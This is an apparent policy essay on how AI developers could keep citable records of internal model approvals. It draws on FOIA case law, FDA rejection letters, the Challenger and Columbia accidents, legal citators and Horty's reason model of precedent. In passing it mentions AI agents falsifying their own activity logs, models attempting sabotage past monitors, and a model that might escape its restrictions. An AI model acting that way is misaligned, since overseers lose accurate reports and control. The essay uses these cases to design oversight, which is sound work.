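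White's first reason was that publishing an explanation written after a decision could not harm the thinking that led to it. Advisers may soften their advice if they expect the public to read it, and the decision may be worse as a result. But the General Counsel had already made up his mind when he explained a dismissal to a regional director. The public also has a much stronger interest in the reasons an agency adopted, which White called its "working law", than in those it considered and rejected.

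A complaint is different because it starts a lawsuit. The General Counsel must argue one side before the Board, and the memorandum may reveal his strategy. Secrecy also harms the public less here, because the legal theory will come out at the hearing and the Board or the courts will make the final decision. A dismissed charge never gets a hearing, so outsiders have no later chance to learn the General Counsel's reasons.

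For AI developers, this reasoning suggests that the case for a record others can read is stronger for internal deployments than for public releases. When a company releases a model to the public, it normally publishes a system card, and outsiders can test the model themselves. When it approves a model only for its own staff, there may be no later event that reveals its reasons, as with a dismissed charge.

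### Limits of the working-law rule

A developer worried that its safety staff would become less candid could also use the Court's division between advice and final reasons. It could keep staff drafts private and open only the executives' final reasons to a wider group. But the Court held that an agency can no longer withhold an internal memorandum as advice once a final opinion expressly adopts it. White thought this would rarely inhibit anyone, because employees tend to be pleased when others learn that their suggestions became policy.

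That leaves out the colleague whose advice the agency rejected. White thought the public was only marginally concerned with rejected arguments. This is reasonable for a legal rule, but a rejected argument may be the most valuable part of the record of a safety decision. If a tester warned that a model could escape its restrictions and executives approved it anyway, the people reviewing the model's successor need to know about the warning, especially if the tester turned out to be right.

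White also admitted in a footnote that the division between documents written before and after a decision is not always clear. A final opinion explains one case and guides similar ones later, so the way officials write it may affect those later decisions. He considered the risk to candor negligible. The risk may be larger at a developer that keeps decision records so that colleagues can rely on them, because an executive who expects a sentence to be quoted back later has a reason to leave it out.

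The Act offers little protection against agencies that avoid disclosure by putting less in writing. Sears complained that some memoranda referred only to "the circumstances of the case" without explaining them. The Court refused to make the agency explain, because the Act requires agencies to disclose certain opinions but not to write opinions they would not otherwise have to write. In April 1971, before Sears made its request, the General Counsel's office stopped preparing a separate Appeals Memorandum when it upheld a refusal, and expanded its letter to the losing party instead. The letter still gave reasons, but an office with worse motives could comply by writing less.

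On its *Advice Memos* page, the NLRB still publishes memoranda that direct dismissals, and it cites the *Sears* decision as the reason.

AI developers have no such duty, because the Act covers federal agencies, not private companies. If a developer gave a decision record to an agency, someone could request it, but the agency could withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A developer could adopt the working-law rule voluntarily, but this would carry the risk the trial judge saw in the General Counsel's offer. Lawmakers could also impose a similar rule.

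### Refusal letters for new drugs

When the FDA reviews a new drug and cannot approve it in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and often how to fix them. For many years the agency kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. The company decided how much to disclose, and patients and investors usually had no way to check the company's account.

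In 2015 *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published a comparison of the letters with the companies' own announcements. Peter Lurie and colleagues, several of them FDA employees, had access to the confidential texts. They took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 and matched the reasons in each against the company's press release. Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, give the main results:

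| What Lurie and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters for which the company issued no press release | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Letters for which the press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 (21%) |
| FDA reasons that a press release mentioned | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Requests for a new clinical trial that a press release mentioned | 19 of 32 (59%) |

No company published the letter itself, as Doshi (2015), in *The many problems of the research enterprise*, pointed out.

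Karst and Torrente, who were industry lawyers, objected that the study did not establish which reasons were important enough for investors to need them. This is a fair criticism of the 14% figure, because the letters listed about 11 reasons on average and a press release could omit the minor ones without misleading anybody. The FDA overstated the findings when it cited the study as evidence that companies "often misrepresent" its decisions, since the study mainly measured omissions. The omissions about clinical trials are more troubling, because a new trial usually means a long delay and a large expense. In 13 of 32 cases, the company did not mention that the FDA had asked for one.

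Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends when it declines to begin a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters and found that companies had disclosed only 16 of them and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal.

### Publication, pause and publication again

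In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the refusal letters. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes him as saying that industry objections had never been the issue and that redacting the letters would have taken too many staff.

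In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved, but Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of them were already on the agency's website. The bigger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about drugs that were still under consideration or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them.

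*Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) found that the FDA's criticisms of clinical trials and statistics were largely readable, while its criticisms of manufacturing were largely blacked out because they tended to reveal trade secrets. An AI developer could similarly try publishing its concerns about a model's behavior while redacting how it trained the model. But detailed evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon may itself be dangerous, a problem the FDA mostly avoids, so the safety findings would sometimes need the heaviest redaction.

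Opponents attacked the policy on legal grounds. Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) described it as a break with the FDA's long practice of treating every part of an unapproved application as confidential. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at that firm, argued at a conference in June 2026 that publication violated the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The FDA had already suspended the releases in April, after a law firm acting for an unnamed client petitioned for fuller redaction and more involvement of the companies concerned. In July the government confirmed the pause, and days later the FDA posted 14 more letters, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reports.

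On October 2, the FDA promised in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) to be as forthcoming as possible about the scientific basis for its decisions. Six weeks later, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported what looked like another pause in publishing the letters. The commissioner who championed the policy had left. He had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish the letters, and the agency had planned a new rule for October, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. The tax rulings have stayed open for half a century under a statute, section 6110, while the FDA's policy, which rested on the agency's discretion, stopped at least once within its first year. Developers' voluntary commitments are closer to the FDA's policy than to section 6110.

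### Did publication change what companies disclose?

The early evidence is limited but consistent with the expected effect. Analysts interviewed for BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* thought that companies had begun to give more detail about refusals. In February 2026 Disc Medicine published its letter alongside its own announcement, which companies had rarely done. But Ritu Baral, one of the analysts, had yet to see a formal quantitative study, and analysts themselves benefit from more disclosure. Repeating Lurie's comparison using letters sent after September 2025 would be a much better test.

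Companies have a plausible reason to change, because investors can now compare an announcement with the FDA's own words. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns companies that plaintiffs and regulators may cite any discrepancy against them.

Baral also gave an example of the earlier unequal access. One company kept insisting that it needed more clarity about why the FDA had refused its drug. She managed to get the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, which showed that the FDA's position had been clear and consistent. Other investors never learned this. The minutes of such meetings are still private, and companies are very reluctant to release them.

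Publication may also change what goes into the letters. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies and the FDA would both write differently once they knew the public would read the result, and he expected everyone to adapt. The letters could become clearer or more guarded, but nobody quoted in the article offered a measurement of the effect.

A company can now point to the FDA's published reasons for refusing a similar drug, but the letters are not fully citable because the agency's announcements did not commit it to answering such an argument. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes proposals to make the letters easier to find and understand. Gabriela Lenarczyk and her co-authors want a publication deadline, and a short neutral summary wherever redactions leave a letter unreadable. They would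 let companies propose redactions if they identify the exact lines and explain why each is confidential. The regulator would have the final say, as it does in Europe, but an AI developer redacting its own decision records has no regulator to review its redactions.

In the FDA case, the regulator wrote the letter and the company wrote the announcement, so a reader could check one against the other. An AI developer, by contrast, writes both the private reasons and the public system card. Lurie's method could still work there, because his team published its counts while the letters stayed confidential. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, could compare a developer's decision records with its system cards and report how many of the reasons and objections were made public.

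## Can relying on past approvals make later ones less safe?

If an AI developer made its old release decisions easier to find, its staff would probably rely on them more. That could be dangerous when an old approval tolerated a small fault. The next team may treat that fault as normal and check only that its own system's fault is not much worse, and later teams may do the same. After enough approvals, the company may be running a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

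The best-documented example comes from NASA. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its rocket boosters had failed. For almost two years, NASA's formal reviews had accepted damage to the seals in the boosters' joints.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, to hold in hot gas, with the second as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the seals at all. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this in the reviews before the next flight.

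Before every shuttle launch, NASA held a series of reviews, starting with the engineers and ending at headquarters. The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged seals in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a seal, and cited a laboratory test in which a seal had held with 0.095 inches missing. The margin was only about 5%, but the reviewers accepted it and the next shuttle flew.

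Later reviews built on that decision, as the Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight record shows.

| Review | Damage found on an earlier flight | How managers described it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Erosion in two joints, up to 0.040 inches | "Acceptable" |
| September 1984 | Erosion up to 0.046 inches; first soot past a main seal | "Allowable" |
| February 1985 | Gas past main seals; heat reached a backup seal | "Acceptable risk" |
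| July 1985 | A main seal eroded 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup eroded 0.032 inches | "Closed" |
| September 1985 | Erosion up to 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| November 1985 | Erosion of 0.075 inches; gas past two other main seals | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| December 1985 | Erosion in two joints, up to 0.039 inches | No anomalies reported |

The damage also became more common. Gas eroded the seals or leaked past them on one of the first nine flights and on 11 of the next 15.

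The February 1985 review shows how an old approval can be used in place of an argument. The January flight had been the coldest so far, with the seals at 53°F, and Thiokol warned in an 18-page briefing that low temperatures made leaks more likely. Headquarters saw a single chart, which left out the temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable because the seals were exposed only briefly and had a backup, and it cited the 1984 review. But NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup seal in December 1982.

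By July the damage was nearly twice the maximum Thiokol had calculated in 1984. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA, explained that the calculation assumed the main seal had worked, and that a leak test at higher pressure would ensure this in future. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, was not persuaded. The damage was in a different type of joint from the one that later failed, but she thought an analysis that was wrong for one type was suspect for the other.

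The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the next seem less risky. A run of successes is weak evidence about rare disasters. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%.

### Vaughan's explanation

The standard account of this history is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan told Times Higher Education that she spent years reading the review documents before interviewing anyone, because she distrusted what people remembered after such a public disaster. She concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct, and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. In this process, engineers repeatedly reinterpreted a departure from the design as something they understood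 and could tolerate.

In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not look like warnings. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage came in conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so frequent that it looked like normal performance. She writes that a first decision that leads to no obvious failure "sets a precedent", and that newcomers who object may give way once they learn the reasoning behind it.

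NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the design rules had prohibited the tank from shedding such debris. Yet the same part of the tank had lost foam on at least seven flights, including Columbia's last. That was about a tenth of the flights with usable images. After one such loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk and another decided that it was not a safety issue. The 1992 hazard report came up again in a review in late 2002, when managers agreed that it was safe to keep flying. The Board thought this decision may have encouraged managers to reason in the same way about the strike on Columbia.

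The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that on both shuttles the first acceptance of damage "established a precedent", and that NASA's record of past experience then stretched like an "elastic waistband" to fit worse damage. It added that "taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct." Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing these conclusions, as NASA's history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, so the Board's endorsement is weaker evidence for her theory than the history of the foam decisions.

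### A good record did not stop the drift

NASA's records were far more detailed than anything AI developers are publicly known to keep about internal deployment. Staff measured the seal damage, stated their reasons and presented both to several levels of management. In August 1985, Thiokol and NASA's booster managers gave headquarters a full history of the seal problems. They recommended faster work on a fix but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The readers had most of the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion. The Rogers Commission thought the history was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

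After Challenger, the Commission told NASA to record its launch reviews, and NASA built systems to track every anomaly and look for trends. It also began to label familiar problems "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on new ones. Foam loss became one of these problems, so it got less attention. According to Vaughan, budget cuts later weakened the analysis of trends.

The records were worse at carrying objections forward into later decisions. In 1978 and 1979, NASA engineers sent their superior two memos criticizing the joint design, the second of which called Thiokol's position on it "completely unacceptable". The first had gone unanswered for a year, and the Commission found no reply to the second. Both memos were on file, but nobody approving a later flight had to respond to them.

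### Was it an honest mistake?

There are other explanations of the Challenger disaster besides Vaughan's. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the leading one before her book was groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts. The Rogers Commission placed more blame on individuals. It found, according to NASA's own history *Power to Explore*, that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

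The Commission's evidence is also hard to reconcile with Vaughan's finding, as the website Psych Safety summarizes it, that no rules were broken. NASA required staff to report any formal constraint on launches to a higher level of management. In July 1985 Mulloy put such a constraint on the boosters, and higher-level managers apparently never learned of it. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. That same month Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

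These objections weaken the claim that NASA's engineers shared one sincere belief more than they weaken the point about precedent, because a manager under pressure can use an old approval as an excuse just as easily as an honest manager can be misled by one. A more serious limitation is that both cases ended in disaster. Vaughan acknowledges that NASA stopped flying to fix other problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, and nobody has counted how many of the faults it accepted turned out to be harmless. The two accidents show that this kind of drift can happen, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

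### How small steps can avoid a review

An AI developer could drift in the same way if it compared each new model only with the one before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has publicly analyzed the risks of a model that scores 100 on some measure of dangerous ability, and its policy requires a new review when a model scores 20% higher. It then builds four models for internal use.

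| Model | Score | Gain over its predecessor | Gain over the publicly analyzed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly analyzed model | 100 | – | – |
| First internal model | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second internal model | 119 | 8% | 19% |
| Third internal model | 130 | 9% | 30% (review due) |
| Fourth internal model | 142 | 9% | 42% |

If staff compare each model with its predecessor, none needs a review, even though the last scores 42% higher than the model the company analyzed. If they compare each model with the analyzed one instead, the third needs a review.

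Anthropic's policy is safer because it compares internal models with publicly analyzed ones, so small steps still add up. But it tests whether the new risks "significantly exceed" the old ones and sets no numerical threshold, such as 20%, so the standard could still slip in another way. If the company decided that a 19% gain was not significant, someone could later argue that 22% was hardly different.

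Each new analysis also moves the baseline. In the example, once the company has published an analysis of the third model, the fourth is only 9% above the baseline, and no further review is due until a model scores 156. Moving the baseline is reasonable for a disclosure rule, because outsiders have had a chance to examine the third model, but it doesn't limit the total risk the company accepts. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly make up for this because they must assess the absolute level of risk, but they don't cover every internal model.

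Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for full assessments. Its October 2024 policy called for one after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training that accounts for better methods, or after six months of other improvements. The time limit would have required an assessment even if a slow series of small gains never reached the numerical trigger.

### When caution outlives its reasons

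A cautious decision can also last too long. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, automatically required stronger safeguards if a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and operate independently. A year later the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not call for such safeguards and should prompt further tests instead. It also found that testing every three months had kept its teams running tests when they could have been designing better ones, so that outdated precaution may have made its safety work worse.

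A harder case is Anthropic's earlier pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels", whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was abandoning a precaution because of a forecast, and it stood to gain commercially from doing so.

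Needless caution can waste a company's time and money and sometimes prevent better safety work, but mistakenly approving a dangerous model may cause irreversible harm. This difference is a good reason to let cautious precedents stand until someone explains why they are out of date, and to make permissive ones easier to reopen.

### Keeping precedent without the drift

Giving up precedent altogether would also be risky. Staff would have to reargue settled questions for every model, and an executive in a hurry could treat two similar models differently without explaining why. Precedent is especially useful just before a launch, when the pressure to go ahead is greatest.

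The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers warned that the cold could make the seals fail, but company executives and NASA managers rejected calls for a delay. The facts behind earlier launch approvals supported the engineers. No shuttle had flown with its seals below 53°F, and Challenger's were at about 31°F. The managers looked only at flights with damaged seals, and those flights showed no clear link between temperature and damage. Had they included flights without seal damage, they would have seen that the type of joint that failed on Challenger had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

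Developers could therefore state the conditions each approval covers and give it an expiry date. Approval of an internal model could lapse after three months, or sooner if staff retrain the model or give it new permissions. But people can renew an approval out of habit. Mulloy's constraint on the boosters worked much like an expiry date, because it required managers to justify every flight until someone fixed the seals. He could also waive it, and did so six times in a row. Before Challenger's launch, staff wrongly marked the problem as closed at Thiokol's request, so nobody raised it. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who had requested the closure while his team was still working on a fix, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Renewal should require new evidence, and someone other than the person who wants to launch should decide.

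A company could limit slow drift by comparing every model with an early one as well as with the latest, and by setting a ceiling that no new analysis can move. In the invented example, a ceiling of 140 would stop the fourth model even after the company had analyzed the third. Comparison becomes harder when tests go out of date, as some of OpenAI's have, but a developer could keep the early model and run it through each new test.

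After an incident, the company should also re-examine the approvals that led to it, and finish before it approves anything similar. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, a large piece of foam damaged a booster on another shuttle. Managers asked for an explanation by December 5, although the next launch was due on November 10, and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. NASA later set up a center to re-examine recurring problems that its engineers had judged safe, going back to the start of the shuttle program. Vaughan questioned how the center would overturn long-accepted judgments while the pressure to launch continued. Reviewers at an AI developer would have the same difficulty, especially if they reported to the executive who had approved the model.

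## What would a citable internal record contain, and how would it bind?

NASA kept the memos in which its engineers criticized the booster joints, but nobody approving a later flight had to respond to them. To avoid this, a developer needs records detailed enough to compare an old case with a new one, and a rule that whoever decides the new case must respond to the old one. No AI developer is publicly known to have both.

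Research on AI risk offers little help with the form of such a record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines each stage of managing these risks but leaves out recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. A workable design therefore has to borrow from courts, legal theory and one recent proposal about AI companies, and nobody has tested the combination.

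### The fields of the record

| Field | What staff enter | Why a later decision-maker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A number that the company never changes or reuses | People can cite the decision even if the company renames or deletes the model |
| Exact question | One question with a yes-or-no answer | Permission to test a model is different from permission to let it run unattended |
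| Model version and use | The saved version, its tools and permissions, and who may use it | Internal models keep changing after approval |
| Evidence | Test results, their dates and known gaps | A reader can check whether the results still hold |
| Objections and replies | Each serious objection, entered before the decision, and the answer to it | The objector may turn out to be right |
| Outcome | Allowed, refused or allowed with conditions | Later teams will want to know what safeguards the company required |
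| Deciding reasons | What settled the question, and any earlier decision followed, distinguished or overruled | These reasons determine how far the decision reaches |
| Named owner | The person who made the decision | Colleagues know whom to ask and who is responsible |
| Authority level | The owner's rank in the approval process | A reader can tell who may overrule the decision |
| Expiry conditions | A date, and any changes that end the approval sooner | An old approval cannot quietly cover a new situation |
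| Later history | Later decisions that followed, distinguished or overruled this one | Nobody relies on a decision the company has abandoned |

The question in the record needs careful wording because a company can ask several about the same model. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must decide whether to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it. A better question than "may we use it?", which is too vague, would be whether 40 named engineers may use a particular version as a coding agent for 90 days, without internet access. Anyone who later wants to give 400 engineers access can then see that the old answer does not cover that request.

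Staff should attach a copy of the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision. A link to a page that someone later edits would not settle a discrepancy like the one between OpenAI's two figures for Sol.

The deciding reasons are the hardest field to fill in. A system card may report dozens of results, most of which made no difference to the outcome. For each result, the owner can ask whether the decision would have been the same without it. If so, the result belongs under evidence. When several executives decide together, they may agree on the outcome for different reasons, and the record should show those differences. Otherwise a later team may rely on a reason that only one of them accepted.

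The date and authority level matter when old decisions conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two earlier cases require opposite results in a new one, and includes time and court hierarchy in a formal model of precedent. A company could use a simpler rule, such as following the decision from the higher level, or the more recent one if both came from the same level.

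The company also has to keep the records long enough. Under the EU code, developers keep technical documentation for at least 10 years after a model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A similar period would suit decision records, but if the model is never released, the period would have to start from the decision.

### The decision record in *Who Can Say No?*

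The closest existing proposal is in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people give away control of AI "one delegation at a time". The paper proposes that every consequential decision leave a record before anyone acts on it. The record would identify the people who provided the evidence, anyone who objected in advance and the person who made the decision. It would also state the objections, whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision, and the outcome.

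They define "decision" broadly, because a release may be the last of hundreds of choices that made it nearly inevitable. Their examples include which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. The broad definition suits internal deployment, where a model may come into wide use without anything like a launch. It could also produce more records than anyone would read, so a company would need to decide which choices are important enough to record.

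Under the proposal, a supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would be a team inside the company with independent funding and the power to halt certain actions. The summary would state that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld from the summary, and could never conceal that the record existed.

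Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave objectors' names with the supervisor and out of the record, so that a junior employee could say no without being punished for it. But if an executive overrode a warning, the record would name the executive. This is fair, since the executive has more power and made the choice. Withholding objectors' names does make the record less useful as precedent, because a later team may want to know whether an objection came from a specialist. The record could give the objector's field, unless the group is so small that this would identify the person.

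The proposal describes two ways a half-finished version could fail. In one, the company keeps good records and the owner has to explain a bad decision, but the explanation cannot lead to a correction or a penalty, so "the name is decoration." In the other, staff log a real objection only after the decision. The file then shows that the company heard dissent, even though it came too late to affect the outcome. Software could prevent this by closing and time-stamping the objections field before the owner can enter an outcome.

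Punishing executives for every bad result could also distort their decisions. They may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who protects a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers judge whether the decision's owner disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, regardless of what happened later.

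The evidence for this is weak. The proposal lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the countersigning of royal decisions, but acknowledges that these analogies don't establish that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

The proposal would have each company publish a decision register, an indexed collection of its decision records. The larger gap for precedent is that an owner could complete every part of a new record without opening an old one. The register would help outsiders see who was responsible for a decision, but it would not require the company to explain why it treated two similar models differently. For that, each record also needs to state the exact question decided, the reasons that determined the answer, and what later happened to the decision.

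Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a register of AI agents, which would be useful because internal deployment often means leaving agents to run for weeks. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate monitoring system would log what the agent did, which matters because agents falsified their own activity logs during this summer's incident at OpenAI.

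### How a safety case differs

A safety case, such as those Google DeepMind prepares, is only an argument that one system is safe enough for one use. A decision record also shows what the company did with that argument. For example, executives may accept the safety case but add conditions, or refuse permission because too few people are available to monitor the model.

Someone reading one safety case at a time can also miss an inconsistency. Suppose one team argues that a monitor is good enough because it catches 99% of attempted sabotage in tests, and six months later another team argues that 90% is good enough for a similar model. Each argument may look reasonable alone, and reviewers will notice the lower standard only if they compare the two. A decision record that named the earlier case would make them do so.

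Precedent can't replace a safety case, though. A company's past acceptance of a 90% monitor is not evidence that such a monitor is safe. The decision record works best with the safety case attached as evidence and any dissent report entered as an objection. A developer that already writes safety cases and dissent reports would have little to add beyond the question, the reasons and the links to earlier decisions.

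### A citator for release decisions

Before relying on an old case, an American lawyer looks it up in a citator, an index that lists the later decisions citing the case and labels how they treated it. The main commercial services, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, employ editors to assign the labels and use colored flags to warn readers that a case may no longer be reliable.

Overruling is only one way a later case can limit an earlier one, and it may be rare. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) analyzed 239 pairs of cases in which a commercial citator had flagged the later case as treating the earlier one negatively. Experts accepted the label "distinguished" for 132 pairs and "overruled" for only six. The sample was not random, but it suggests that someone who checks only whether a decision has been overruled may miss most of the ways later judges limited it.

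A developer could start with three labels: followed, distinguished and overruled. When the owner of a new decision cites an old one, the register would add the new decision's identifier and the label to the old record. Suppose an approval has been distinguished four times, always because the later model had internet access. An engineer who looks up the approval learns that the company has never extended it to a connected model, even though no single record contains that rule.

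The label should apply to a particular question, because one decision may settle several. Vanderbilt University's guide to legal research warns that a later court may have criticized a case on an issue unrelated to the one a lawyer cares about. Similarly, a company might abandon the part of an old approval that covered logging but keep the part that covered access.

Commercial citators make many mistakes. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) describes a study by Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of cases that at least one of three services had labeled as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of them. Niedringhaus (2019) notes in a review of the study that Hellyer also found that one wrong label could lead to others.

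A developer has an advantage over a commercial citator, whose editors must work out what a judge meant. The owner of a release decision can choose the label while writing the reasons. But the owner may prefer "distinguished" when "overruled" would be more honest, because pointing out a difference is less awkward than admitting that the company has changed its mind. A colleague should therefore check the label.

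AI could help with that check. The best models that Demir and Canbaz tested, all from 2025, were right 79% of the time with five broad categories and 68% with more detailed labels. Newer models would probably do better. Some disagreement would remain, because the experts accepted more than one detailed label for 19% of the pairs.

### Horty's reason model

A citator shows how people have treated an old decision, but not whether they were entitled to treat it that way. Since any two cases differ in some respect, a court could distinguish almost any precedent unless it had a way to tell which differences count.

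The philosopher John Horty's reason model of precedent builds on Grant Lamond's argument, in *Do precedents create rules?*, that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case and does not create a rule. In Horty's model, a court that decides a case ranks its deciding reason above the opposing factors that were present. Later courts may decide as they like as long as they don't contradict the rankings from earlier cases. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty describes courts as building up a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece.

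Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates the reason model with a case in which an airline refuses to let a passenger bring a crocodile on board. A court rules that this was not discrimination because the animal posed a safety or hygiene risk. The passenger had kept the crocodile on a leash or in a cage, which counted in his favor, so the court has ranked the risk above the restraint. Another passenger then brings a leashed dog that poses a similar risk. The court can no longer rule for this passenger on the ground that the dog is leashed, but it may do so on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, since that reason was absent from the crocodile case.

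More formally, a case consists of a set of factors *X*, a deciding reason *R* and an outcome. *R* contains only factors in *X* that favor the outcome. The case ranks a reason *V* above a reason *U* if *V* favors the winning side and includes everything in *R*, and *U* contains only factors in *X* that favor the losing side. A collection of cases is consistent if it never ranks two reasons each above the other. A new decision is permitted if adding it to a consistent collection keeps the collection consistent. An outcome is required if every available reason for the opposite outcome would make the collection inconsistent.

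### A worked example

Suppose a developer must decide whether its staff may use a series of models. The factors favoring use are full logging of what the model does (p1) and access restricted to a few named people (p2). The factors against it are an unresolved question about whether the model has reached a capability threshold (h1) and internet access (h2). In the last column, "<" means "ranks below".

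| Case | Factors for use | Factors against use | What the company may do | Decision and reason | Main ranking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | p1, p2 | h1 | Either | Allows use because of p1 and p2 together | {h1} < {p1, p2} |
| Repeat of Case 1 | p1, p2 | h1 | Must allow | Allows use for the same reason | None |
| Case 2 | p1, p2 | h1, h2 | Either | Refuses because of h2 | {p1, p2} < {h2} |
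| Case 3 | p1 | h2 | Must refuse | Refuses because of h2 | None |

In Case 1, the company decides that full logging and restricted access together outweigh the unresolved threshold. When another team brings a model with the same three factors, the only reason to refuse is the unresolved threshold. Refusing would mean ranking the threshold above the two safeguards, which contradicts Case 1, so the company must allow the use.

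Case 2 adds internet access. Nobody has yet weighed that danger against the safeguards, so the company may either extend the approval in Case 1 or distinguish it. It refuses approval because of the internet access, and Case 1 still stands for models without it.

The refusal also ranks internet access above each safeguard separately, because the company refused even though each was present. This settles Case 3, in which the model has full logging and internet access, but access isn't restricted and no threshold question is open. Logging is the only reason to allow use, and it already ranks below internet access, so the company must refuse even though there is one danger fewer than in Case 2.

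This result depends on how the executives worded their reason in Case 2. If they had refused because of the internet access and the unresolved threshold together, Case 3 would be open, because only one of those factors is present. As Mullins notes, a deciding reason that contains more factors constrains fewer later cases. So if internet access worried the executives only because the model might be a skilled hacker, they should record both factors.

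The example also shows why the record needs a separate field for reasons. Horty describes a simpler "result model", which ignores the stated reasons. Under this model, an old refusal controls a new case only if the new case has all the old factors against use and no additional factors in favor. Case 2 would leave Case 3 open, because Case 3 lacks the threshold question.

### How people could escape a precedent

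A team that wants internet access can propose a safeguard that Case 2 lacked, such as a gateway that blocks all but a few approved websites. The company is then free to allow the use. If it does, the new decision adds to the ranking by establishing that logging and a gateway together outweigh internet access.

The team could instead argue that Case 2 was about both dangers, whatever the executives wrote. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. Lawyers often treat it as a kind of distinguishing, but he shows that it removes information from the ranking, while distinguishing adds it. If people narrowed every old decision as far as they could, the stated reasons would no longer constrain anybody, and only the result model would be left.

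Mullins would treat reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, and he sees good reason to reserve it for courts with the power to overrule. A developer could adopt the same rule. Only someone senior enough to overrule a decision could rewrite its deciding reason, and the original wording would remain in the record.

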